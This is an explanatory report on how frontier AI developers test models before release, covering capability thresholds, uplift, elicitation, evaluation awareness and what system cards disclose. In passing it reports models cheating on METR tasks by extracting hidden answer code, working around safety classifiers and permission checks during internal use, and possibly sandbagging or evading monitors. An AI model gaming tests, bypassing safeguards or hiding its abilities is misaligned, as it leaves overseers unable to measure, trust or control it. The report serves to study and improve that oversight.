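# Pre-deployment evaluations of frontier AI models: what is tested, what is published, and what a standard for acceptable risk would need

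## What is tested before a frontier model is released, and what is decided on the results?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. In late 2026 the term covers the newest systems from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Before a company releases a frontier model, its staff test whether the model could contribute to severe harm, and they often invite a few outside organisations to do the same. This testing is usually called pre-deployment evaluation. The company then decides whether to release the model to everyone, release it behind stronger protections, restrict it to customers it has vetted, or hold it back.

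### Three questions about a model

Testers want to know what the model can do, what it tends to do, and whether the company's protections hold.

Tests of the most worrying abilities are called dangerous-capability evaluations. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, they typically cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI research that a model conducts by itself. A model that refuses to answer may still be able to, and a determined user might later find a way to get the answer. Testers therefore often use a helpful-only version of the model, which does not refuse requests.

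A model that can deceive its users may almost never do so. To study how a model tends to behave, testers put it in situations where it could misbehave and watch what it does. Anthropic's main test of this kind is an automated audit that, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), runs the model through thousands of simulated scenarios.

A model's tendencies can also distort a measurement of its ability. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests frontier models, tried to estimate the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how many hours the task would take a skilled human. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success.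 METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

Safeguards are the measures that keep users from drawing on a dangerous capability. They include training the model to refuse, checking who holds an account, and running classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations and block risky ones. Testers act as attackers and look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past the safeguards. The layers can differ in strength. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that when the model was tested as a software agent without the extra safeguards it has in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic released it with cyber safeguards that it rated about as robust as those on its previous top model, and said it had found no jailbreak of critical severity. Safeguards can also block harmless work, and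 Anthropic accepted more of that for a time to gain a wider margin against jailbreaks.

### Frameworks, thresholds, uplift and marginal risk

Most leading developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out in advance which capabilities they test for and how they will respond if a model has them. OpenAI, for example, commits in its *Preparedness Framework* to sufficiently minimise the associated risks before it deploys a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field. At the next level, "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

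High and Critical are capability thresholds. For each threshold, a developer describes a level of ability and promises stronger safeguards or other action if a model reaches it. A model reaches Anthropic's "CB-1" threshold, for example, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. A threshold of this kind is based on a threat model, which is an account of who might cause the harm, by what steps, and where the AI would matter.

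Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. For example, if 10 of 100 novices complete a harmless laboratory exercise with a search engine, and 25 of 100 complete it with both the search engine and the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what already exists. If a rival's equally capable model is free to download, releasing the new one may add little risk, even if its uplift over a search engine is large. The result can therefore depend on the choice of baseline. Passages collected in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) show that OpenAI compares its models' help to novices with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. Under either baseline, a company cannot argue that its model falls below its own threshold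 because a competitor's product is already available. The Frontier Model Forum also describes a quicker comparison, in which a developer checks whether a new model scores consistently below an older one it has already judged safe enough to release.

Developers were testing models before the frameworks existed. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch. METR proposed published frameworks in 2023, and the first one appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve companies that had published one. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, and nine set conditions for halting a deployment. The European Union's legal obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and following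 a Code of Practice is one way to meet them. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

### From the last checkpoint to the release

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair lets readers follow the process from testing to release.

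During training, engineers save copies of the model, known as snapshots or checkpoints. Anthropic tests several of them and bases its final judgement on both the release candidate's results and the trend across earlier snapshots. Its own staff ran most of the tests on Mythos 5.1. Because refusals would have lowered several biology scores, they used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for some of the biology testing.

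In automated biology tests, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. In other tests, specialists worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. On the small chemistry panel, two members found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0.

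Outside organisations examined particular questions. Frontier Design Group ran an exercise in which biologists worked with experts in using language models. METR (2026) examined whether the model could speed up AI research. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR was not paid for the work, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the text. Three weeks later, METR (2026) again had ten business days of access, this time to Claude Opus 5.5.

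Two weeks is fairly typical of the cases on public record, though the range is wide. The earlier figures in the table come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Miclchen used an AI model to compile them and spot-checked the results. Many developers don't disclose a duration, so the list may not be representative.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time for testing |
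|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

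The time available for testing limits what an outsider can attempt. The EU's Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. UK AISI, the British government's testing body, estimated in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that automated tests take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and that its most thorough work, which can include experiments with human participants, takes several weeks. Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, had so little time with Claude Opus 4.6 that it declined to give a formal assessment.

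The developer then compares the results with its thresholds. Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passes CB-1, so it treated the model as if it did. It judged that the model falls short of CB-2, the threshold for replacing the scarce experts a team would need to develop a novel weapon. Its reasons were qualitative: the model produced few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, and made mistakes that take expertise to catch. For AI research, Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress that it could attribute to AI, and did not find one.

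Anthropic chose its safeguards based on these judgements. For CB-1, it applied real-time classifiers, access controls, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, plans for responding quickly to new ones, and security against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up). It also kept tighter limits on advanced biology research than a model below CB-2 would need, because it was somewhat uncertain that the model was below CB-2.

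The developer then decides whether to release the model. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic says outside testers' findings contribute to its launch decisions. None of this certifies that a model is safe, and UK AISI considered the science too new for an independent test to give confident assurance of that.

A developer can release a model even after it crosses a high capability threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With suitable tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for the launch describes how the company significantly strengthened its protections, and OpenAI released the model broadly.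 In such a case, the release decision depends on whether the protections are sufficient, which the capability score does not measure.

### System cards and risk reports

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. OpenAI describes its *GPT-5.6 System Card* as a detailed report of its work to understand and reduce the models' risks before deployment. System cards have grown long, and the one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, on subjects including weapons, child safety, honesty and ordinary performance at work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a similar range and includes results from UK AISI and Apollo Research alongside the company's own.

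Anthropic periodically publishes a risk report on the company as a whole, which argues how much risk its models pose together, given their abilities, the threat models and the protections in place. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, covers its models and conduct as of 15 July, including unreleased models. The section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) makes a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that monitoring would probably limit the harm if they tried.

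When Anthropic releases a new model, it states in the system card whether the model changes the conclusions of the latest risk report. The overall risk assessment can also change for reasons that have little to do with the newest model. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain how its models behave.

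### Use inside the company

Developers often use a frontier model internally for some time before releasing it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that before the November launch, the models had helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Such a model may work on the developer's own code and systems before it has a system card. Even without a public release, it could damage those systems, be stolen, or speed up the development of its successor.

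At this stage, Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, and very rare cases in which it started other agents with the checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal.

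Developers have begun to extend their precautions to this period. While developing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and encrypted the model's checkpoints. The Astra card and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) each have a chapter on internal deployment. Anthropic's risk report covers a review done before staff start using a new model.

METR sees a limit that better testing before release would not remove. If future models show fewer signs of misbehaviour, they may have improved or they may have learned to evade monitoring, and an outsider would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell which. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore proposes studying the developer itself: its internal incidents, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is accelerating its research. METR tried assessing research acceleration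 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was not tied to any release. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

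## How does a dangerous-capability evaluation work, step by step?

Testers work backwards from the harm because nobody can directly test whether a model would help someone carry out a biological attack. They write down how an attack could happen, choose harmless tasks that resemble parts of it, and get the best performance they can from the model. They then compare that performance with what people achieve and judge whether they can rule out the danger. A mistake at any step can make the model look more or less dangerous than it is.

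### The threat model and the proxy tasks

An evaluation starts with a threat model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers usually write their threat scenarios with domain experts, using historical data and projections of future model capabilities. The tests then depend on which attacker the scenario involves. Anthropic's CB-1 tests check whether the model has knowledge that someone with basic technical training lacks, while its CB-2 tests compare the model with experts.

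Many tests target a bottleneck, a step that experts believe stops most attackers. If a lack of laboratory skill stops novices, testers can check whether the model supplies that skill. If it doesn't, the bottleneck remains, however widely people share the model. The test understates the risk if the experts chose the wrong bottleneck, for example because an attacker could hire a technician, or if the threat model omits a route to the harm. It overstates the risk if the threat model assumes an unusually patient and well-funded attacker. Testers can avoid guessing at bottlenecks by simulating a long stretch of the scenario, but that takes more time and people.

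Evaluators then give the model proxy tasks, which are harmless tasks on which success suggests ability at a harmful one. Anthropic has its models predict how changes to the shell of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, affect how it assembles. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model specialised for the life sciences, includes a test of the same name. The company Sequitur Research tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the larger of the two models OpenAI released in November 2026, by simulating several weeks of laboratory work on three harmless organisms. The model had to design the experiments, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes without further guidance.

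A proxy is often tidier than the real task, and a good score then overstates the model's practical ability. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* makes this criticism of benchmarks that use images chosen for scientific papers, because daily laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. In response, OpenAI built 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. Scores are also too high if the answers were in the model's training data. Bio-Probe, one of OpenAI's newer tests, avoids this by asking the model to predict the outcomes of 21 experiments that seven academics have not yet published.

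Automatic marking can wrongly fail an answer or wrongly pass one. One of Anthropic's older tests measures whether a model can design DNA that would get past DNA-synthesis companies' checks on orders. The marking scheme can reject approaches that might work and pass designs that would have no biological function. Anthropic doubts that the scores show much about whether the designs would work in reality, and plans to retire the test.

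### Eliciting the model's best performance

Testers have days or weeks with a model, while its eventual users may have months. If the testers use poor prompts or leave out useful tools, they underestimate what those users will be able to do with it. The effort to avoid this is called elicitation. Participants in Anthropic's exercises with human experts generally worked with a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 that could reason at length, search the web and use research tools. Testers can also train a model further on the dangerous subject, as OpenAI did with its downloadable gpt-oss models.

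The result also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a model solves a hard task in 10% of attempts. A tester who tries once will usually see a failure, but over ten independent attempts the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The 65% figure is more relevant if an attacker could tell which answer was correct. Otherwise, the 10% average success rate is a better guide.

If testers count a refusal as a wrong answer, the score understates what the model can do. Even helpful-only models sometimes refuse. Anthropic saw its helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 refuse or underperform on a small fraction of biology tasks and judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. SecureBio, an independent group that tests models for biological risks, leaves refused questions out of its scores. This removes the main distortion, but a smaller one can remain: the score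 may be too high if the refused questions are harder than the rest, or too low if they are easier.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), a set of recommendations, defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to its specific capabilities. Such an evaluation checks whether the model did the right thing given a particular input. By this definition, a refusal rate belongs to a safety evaluation and should not count towards a capability score. Anthropic also warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", and that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a particular set of tests.

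Elicitation can also draw more out of a model than an attacker could. An exercise that pairs each biologist with an expert in using language models may show what a well-organised team could do but exaggerate what a lone novice could do. Developers mostly accept this error, because underestimating a model's capabilities could lead them to release a dangerous model with weak protections.

### Human baselines and uncertainty

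To interpret a model's score, testers need to know how people do on the same task. Experts average about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of difficult questions about laboratory virology, many with images. For a task in designing RNA sequences, Anthropic and the company Dyno Therapeutics compare models with 57 people whom Dyno has tested since 2018, drawn from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology.

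A baseline can be too low if the experts work in a hurry, have little reason to try hard, or answer outside their specialty. The model then looks more dangerous than it is. An unusually strong panel makes the model look less dangerous than it is. Neither kind of comparison measures uplift. Measuring uplift requires an experiment in which some people have the model and others do not.

Human working time is another common measure of task difficulty, especially for software tasks, but difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people about 30 minutes were hardly harder for AI than those taking about 2 minutes. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are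 tenfold increases. Someone who treated the two steps as equal would misjudge how fast the models were improving.

Testers usually report a confidence interval to show how far chance could have moved the result. With few attempts, the interval is wide. A model that fails all ten attempts at a task could still have a true success rate of about 26%, since a model with that rate would fail all ten about 5% of the time.

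The interval does not cover mistakes in the test itself. When Anthropic updated the software that runs VCT, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their ranking. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. By the same reasoning, a gain of 0.03 from one model to the next is weak evidence that the newer model knows more virology.

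### What a low score can rule out

Developers designed many of these tests to rule out dangerous capabilities. In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic committed to finding tests where failure would be strong evidence that a model was not close to a dangerous capability. If the company could not show that a model lacked the capability, it would act as if the model had it.

A low score can be strong evidence that a model is not dangerous, provided the test is easier than the real task. For example, a model that cannot answer questions about a laboratory method is unlikely to guide a novice through it. A model that answers them well removes one obstacle, but a high score does not establish that the model is dangerous, because an attacker may still lack materials, manual skill or the judgement to notice when something has gone wrong.

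Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better prompts or tools. The researchers conclude that evaluations should not be the main way of ensuring that AI systems are safe.

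The objection is logically sound, but how much it matters in practice depends on how far the score falls below the threshold. A model's true ability is its measured performance plus whatever the elicitation missed. To rule out a danger, a developer therefore needs the top of the confidence interval, plus an allowance for the missed ability, to stay below the threshold. Nobody can measure that allowance directly. If the model fails even the simplest parts of a task, it will stay below the threshold with any plausible allowance. If it scores close to the threshold, the conclusion depends mostly on the developer's judgement, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends considering deeper tests.

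As models improved, developers could no longer rule out that they had reached the lower thresholds. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent, a model that could operate a browser and a terminal, as High in biology, although it acknowledged in the *ChatGPT agent* system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could give the kind of help the threshold describes. A classification such as High or CB-1 can therefore mean that the developer could no longer rule out the capability, even if it had not demonstrated it.

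### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, three weeks after Mythos 5.1. It found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in chemical and biological tests and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept the earlier model below CB-2. Anthropic therefore treated Opus 5.5 as CB-1 but not CB-2, and applied the same expanded biological safeguards as on Fable 5.1. Much of the support for this classification comes from the evidence about Mythos 5.1.

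For CB-1, that evidence came from three automated tests. Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's mark for notable performance on both long virology tasks, and on VCT it scored 0.58 against an expert average of 0.221. On the DNA-screening test, it met every criterion for only 1 of 10 target organisms, when even a low level of concern required all 10. Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities may cross the threshold. It had doubts about the DNA-screening test, so the poor result there was only weak evidence against that conclusion.

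The case against CB-2 is less clear-cut. In Frontier Design Group's exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant-disease specialists, and three had general microbiologists. Independent graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others. The best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. Frontier Design Group concluded that generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed. This is uncomfortably close to what CB-2 describes. However, no teams worked without AI, so the exercise cannot show how much the model contributed.

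Other exercises showed the model's limits. Anthropic asked its STEM Fellows, scientists on its staff, to try to design a dangerous agent with the model's help. The model contributed a good deal to the design, but reviewers found significant gaps in the plans and rated them only marginally feasible. Experts found errors of scale and figures that were guesses. The model also tended to tell users that practical obstacles were unimportant until someone challenged it, and it kept returning to the same design however people prompted it.

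Users who knew enough to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes, which supports Anthropic's view that it cannot yet replace a scarce expert. But Anthropic based that judgement on small panels, and the experts rated most of the scenarios they developed with the model as largely feasible.

### GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company as rating both models High for biological and chemical capabilities and Critical for cybersecurity. In biology, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* defines High roughly as giving novices meaningful help in making known threats. Critical in biology covers helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without human intervention.

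OpenAI uses separate sets of biology tests for its High and Critical levels and runs further tests for information. According to Mowshowitz, the new models did slightly worse than before on the High tests and slightly better, on net, on the Critical ones. He doubted that the models deserved the Critical label in biology but was not confident of this.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing by an outside organization. SecureBio received access to the model on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. It tested several versions of the model, including one without the biological classifiers and a "railfree" version that also lacked the model's trained safeguards against biological misuse.

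| Test | What the model must do | GPT-6.2 Astra | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Answer hard virology questions | About 61% | Experts 21.6%; GPT-6 Astra about 58% |
| VCT-v2 | Answer an updated set that is harder to pass by shortcuts | About 61% | GPT-6 Astra about 58% |
| ReproBAIT | Rebuild published biological AI tools from scientific papers | 77.9% to 106.6%, depending on the task | Above the published result in some cases |
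| Advanced Screening Evasion | Evade the screening of DNA orders | 69.8% | GPT-6 Astra 72.8% |

The last two rows are for the railfree version. The similar scores on VCT and VCT-v2 suggest that shortcuts explained little of the model's performance on the older test. SecureBio also found a small improvement on a test about human pathogens and lower scores on tests of molecular biology and of highly specialised knowledge, but no distinct step up in biological capability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra have similar scores at the top of its VCT chart, so two companies with different classification schemes had models with similar measured knowledge.

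The finding SecureBio considered most consequential was that, with the classifiers off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests on the screening-evasion test. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had blocked every request throughout, but a jailbreak can defeat those classifiers, and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted users.

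For the Critical level, the hardest thing to test is whether a model can devise a new threat. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a pilot in which two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get dangerous ideas from the railfree model. They found that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel scenarios. OpenAI kept the details secret because publishing them could create a risk.

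This result supports OpenAI's decision to leave the model below Critical, but the support is limited because OpenAI told the experts to use minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an adversary without specialised knowledge. A specialist who asked the model detailed questions might get more from it, and help to specialists is part of what Critical covers. OpenAI has not yet decided what score on the simulated laboratory work would be concerning, so that result can inform the company's judgement but cannot show whether the model is above or below a threshold.

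### Tests that models have outgrown

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it no longer separates them. The few remaining failures then carry too much weight, and the estimate becomes very uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR, describes one case in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a person about 12 hours. Its test suite had few tasks that long, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

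A test can stop being useful for release decisions long before models score 100%. A low VCT score used to be evidence that a novice using the model would still lack expert knowledge of virology. Every leading model now scores far above the expert average, so the test can no longer provide that evidence, though it still distinguishes between models to some degree.

Saturation can also make a result inconclusive. Anthropic tested how well a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could run a simulated influence campaign. The model's score fell within the range for one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. But the test appeared saturated, and it measured the effect on simulated people, so Anthropic called the result inconclusive.

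Developers can write harder tests. EUREKA-Bench, another of OpenAI's new evaluations, requires a model to invent methods in computational biology and grades their accuracy and novelty separately. But a new test takes time to calibrate and may become too easy within a few model releases. Developers can also stop trying to rule the capability out and rely on safeguards instead. Anthropic says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the protections for that threshold are already in place. That is reasonable as long as the protections hold, but the company then learns less about how far the model is past the threshold.

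### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can distort results if the model changes its behaviour in response. The model might deliberately underperform on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging, or act more carefully in a behavioural test than it would in ordinary use. Both make the model look safer than it is. Evaluation awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that believes a scenario is fictional may do things it would avoid if it thought the consequences were real.

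Test recognition is becoming more common in some of the newest models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Testers often look for this awareness by reading that reasoning, so it is hard to count how often it occurs. In its August risk report, Anthropic says one limitation of its argument about misalignment is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

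There is much less evidence that models use this awareness to hide dangerous abilities. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic also found that the model was among the most capable it had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing side tasks without being detected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which makes the lack of detected sandbagging slightly less reassuring.

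Mowshowitz raises the same worry about the biology results for GPT-6.2. The small decline on the tests for High could be sandbagging, but chance or a side effect of training would produce the same pattern. To tell these apart, testers can check whether the model does worse on weapons-related questions than its performance on ordinary biology would predict, or train it further on the task and see whether the score jumps. They can also examine its internal activity, as Anthropic does when it checks the reliability of its alignment assessment. Sandbagging would have changed little in the decision on High, since OpenAI had already assumed the capability was present. It would matter much more for Critical and CB-2, where the developers relied on poor performance to conclude that a model was below the threshold.

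## How much of this testing is made public?

People outside a company can check a judgement such as "above CB-1 but below CB-2" only if the developer publishes the tests behind it. Anthropic and OpenAI now release long system cards with their major models. But developers less often publish the evidence a reader would need to check the judgement, such as the score that would have changed it or a full record of what the model did.

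### What each developer publishes

In September 2026, *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom) gathered 22 model and system cards containing about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest. An accompanying index, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, lists 28 models: nine from OpenAI, seven from Anthropic, three from Meta, two each from Google DeepMind, Mistral and Thinking Machines, and one each from xAI, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. Its editors chose which models to include, so these counts don't show what share of all releases have a card. The newest entries are from September and predate Google's Gemini 4.

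In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, counted the pages that seven developers had devoted to tests for dangerous capabilities.

| Developer | Model compared in 2025 | Pages on dangerous capabilities | Newest model in the 2026 index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 Opus | 36 of 122 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September) |
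| OpenAI | o3 | 16 of 31.5 | GPT-6 Astra (September) |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 17 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (September) |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 1 of 14.5 | Muse Spark 1.3 (September) |
| xAI | Grok 3 | No card | Grok 4.6 (August) |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 0 of 22 | V4-Pro (August) |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-4 | 0 of 12.5 | None |

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published test results on biology, cybersecurity, AI research and deception. Meta wrote that it had tested whether its models could help with weapons and cyberattacks but gave no figures. DeepSeek's technical report had nothing on safety tests, and Zhipu's had one page on them, which did not cover dangerous capabilities.

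The companies at the bottom of that table have since published more. Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6 as the first Grok model with extensive documentation. The index also includes DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 dates from July 2026. An entry means only that the developer published some documentation, which might be mostly coding and mathematics scores, so it is weak evidence that either company tests for dangerous capabilities.

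A card's length is also a poor guide to how much it contains about severe harm. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 devotes about 16 pages to chemical and biological tests and 14 to cybersecurity, compared with 40 to ordinary capabilities and 27 to the model's welfare.

The largest developers usually publish a model's card at launch or soon after. Anthropic dated the Mythos 5.1 card 1 September, the day of release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, and its card was in Campsie and colleagues' collection by 10 September. Google was slower with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. It published a 17-page card while it still called the model a preview, and promised a detailed technical report once the series was generally available. Even a card published on launch day comes too late for outsiders to influence the release decision.

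### Scores, methods and the rule for a verdict

Developers publish headline scores more often than any other kind of evidence. The number of numerical results in a card ranges from a handful to dozens. Campsie and colleagues point out that two companies may report the same benchmark but use different versions, tools or settings, so a reader often cannot tell which model did better.

Disclosure of methods and baselines is patchier. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on in-house testing software, large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic does not offer to customers. It found similar limits at the other two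 companies. It credited Anthropic with saying more than they did about contamination (test answers getting into a model's training data), but noted that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details it used to give.

The STREAM reporting standard can be used to judge how complete these accounts are. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks and has six groups of questions.

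| Part of the standard | What a report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which threat the test concerns, what result would indicate or rule out the capability, and a sample question with a response |
| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, who or what marked the answers, and how the developer checked the marking |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and how testers sought the best performance |
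| Model performance | Typical or best scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Who the human participants were and how they scored, or why a human comparison was unsuitable |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would prove it wrong, expected near-term performance, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and any notable disagreements |

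STREAM grades how completely a report describes a test. It leaves readers to judge the quality of the test and the risk from the model. A developer could therefore get full marks for a complete description of a bad test, or of a good test that a dangerous model passed easily. The standard is still useful because readers need the description to spot a bad test. Where a detail would help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave it out, show it to an independent body such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

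McCaslin and colleagues found that model reports often omitted basic details about methods. One of their examples is OpenAI's report on o3. OpenAI used a published test of laboratory protocols but replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers can't compare the score with earlier ones unless the developer documents such changes thoroughly.

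Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 would meet many of STREAM's requirements. Anthropic says which version of the model it tested, gives the experts' average score on the virology test, and states what result on the DNA-screening test would begin to cause concern. The card is weaker on interpretation, because Anthropic's case that the model falls short of CB-2 is mostly qualitative and readers cannot work out how much better the model would have had to do to cross the threshold.

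The same gap appears in the card for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams of scientists worked with the model for 16 hours. No plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below CB-2 but asked "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Without such a number, it is unclear how the rise from 8.4 to 15 days affects the verdict. OpenAI's simulated laboratory work also lacks a threshold number.

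A developer may have good reasons to avoid a single cut-off. Several imperfect tests can support a sounder judgement together than any one alone, and a fixed number can become meaningless once models are too capable for the test. The developer could still describe in advance the pattern of results that would change its mind. STREAM asks developers to do this and to state whether they registered that pattern before testing.

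### Transcripts and models that stay inside the company

A transcript records what a model wrote and did during a test. Readers can use it to tell whether a failure came from lack of ability, a refusal or a broken tool, which they usually can't tell from a score. STREAM calls for only one sample response per test. The most detailed public accounts of transcripts in 2026 came after something had gone wrong.

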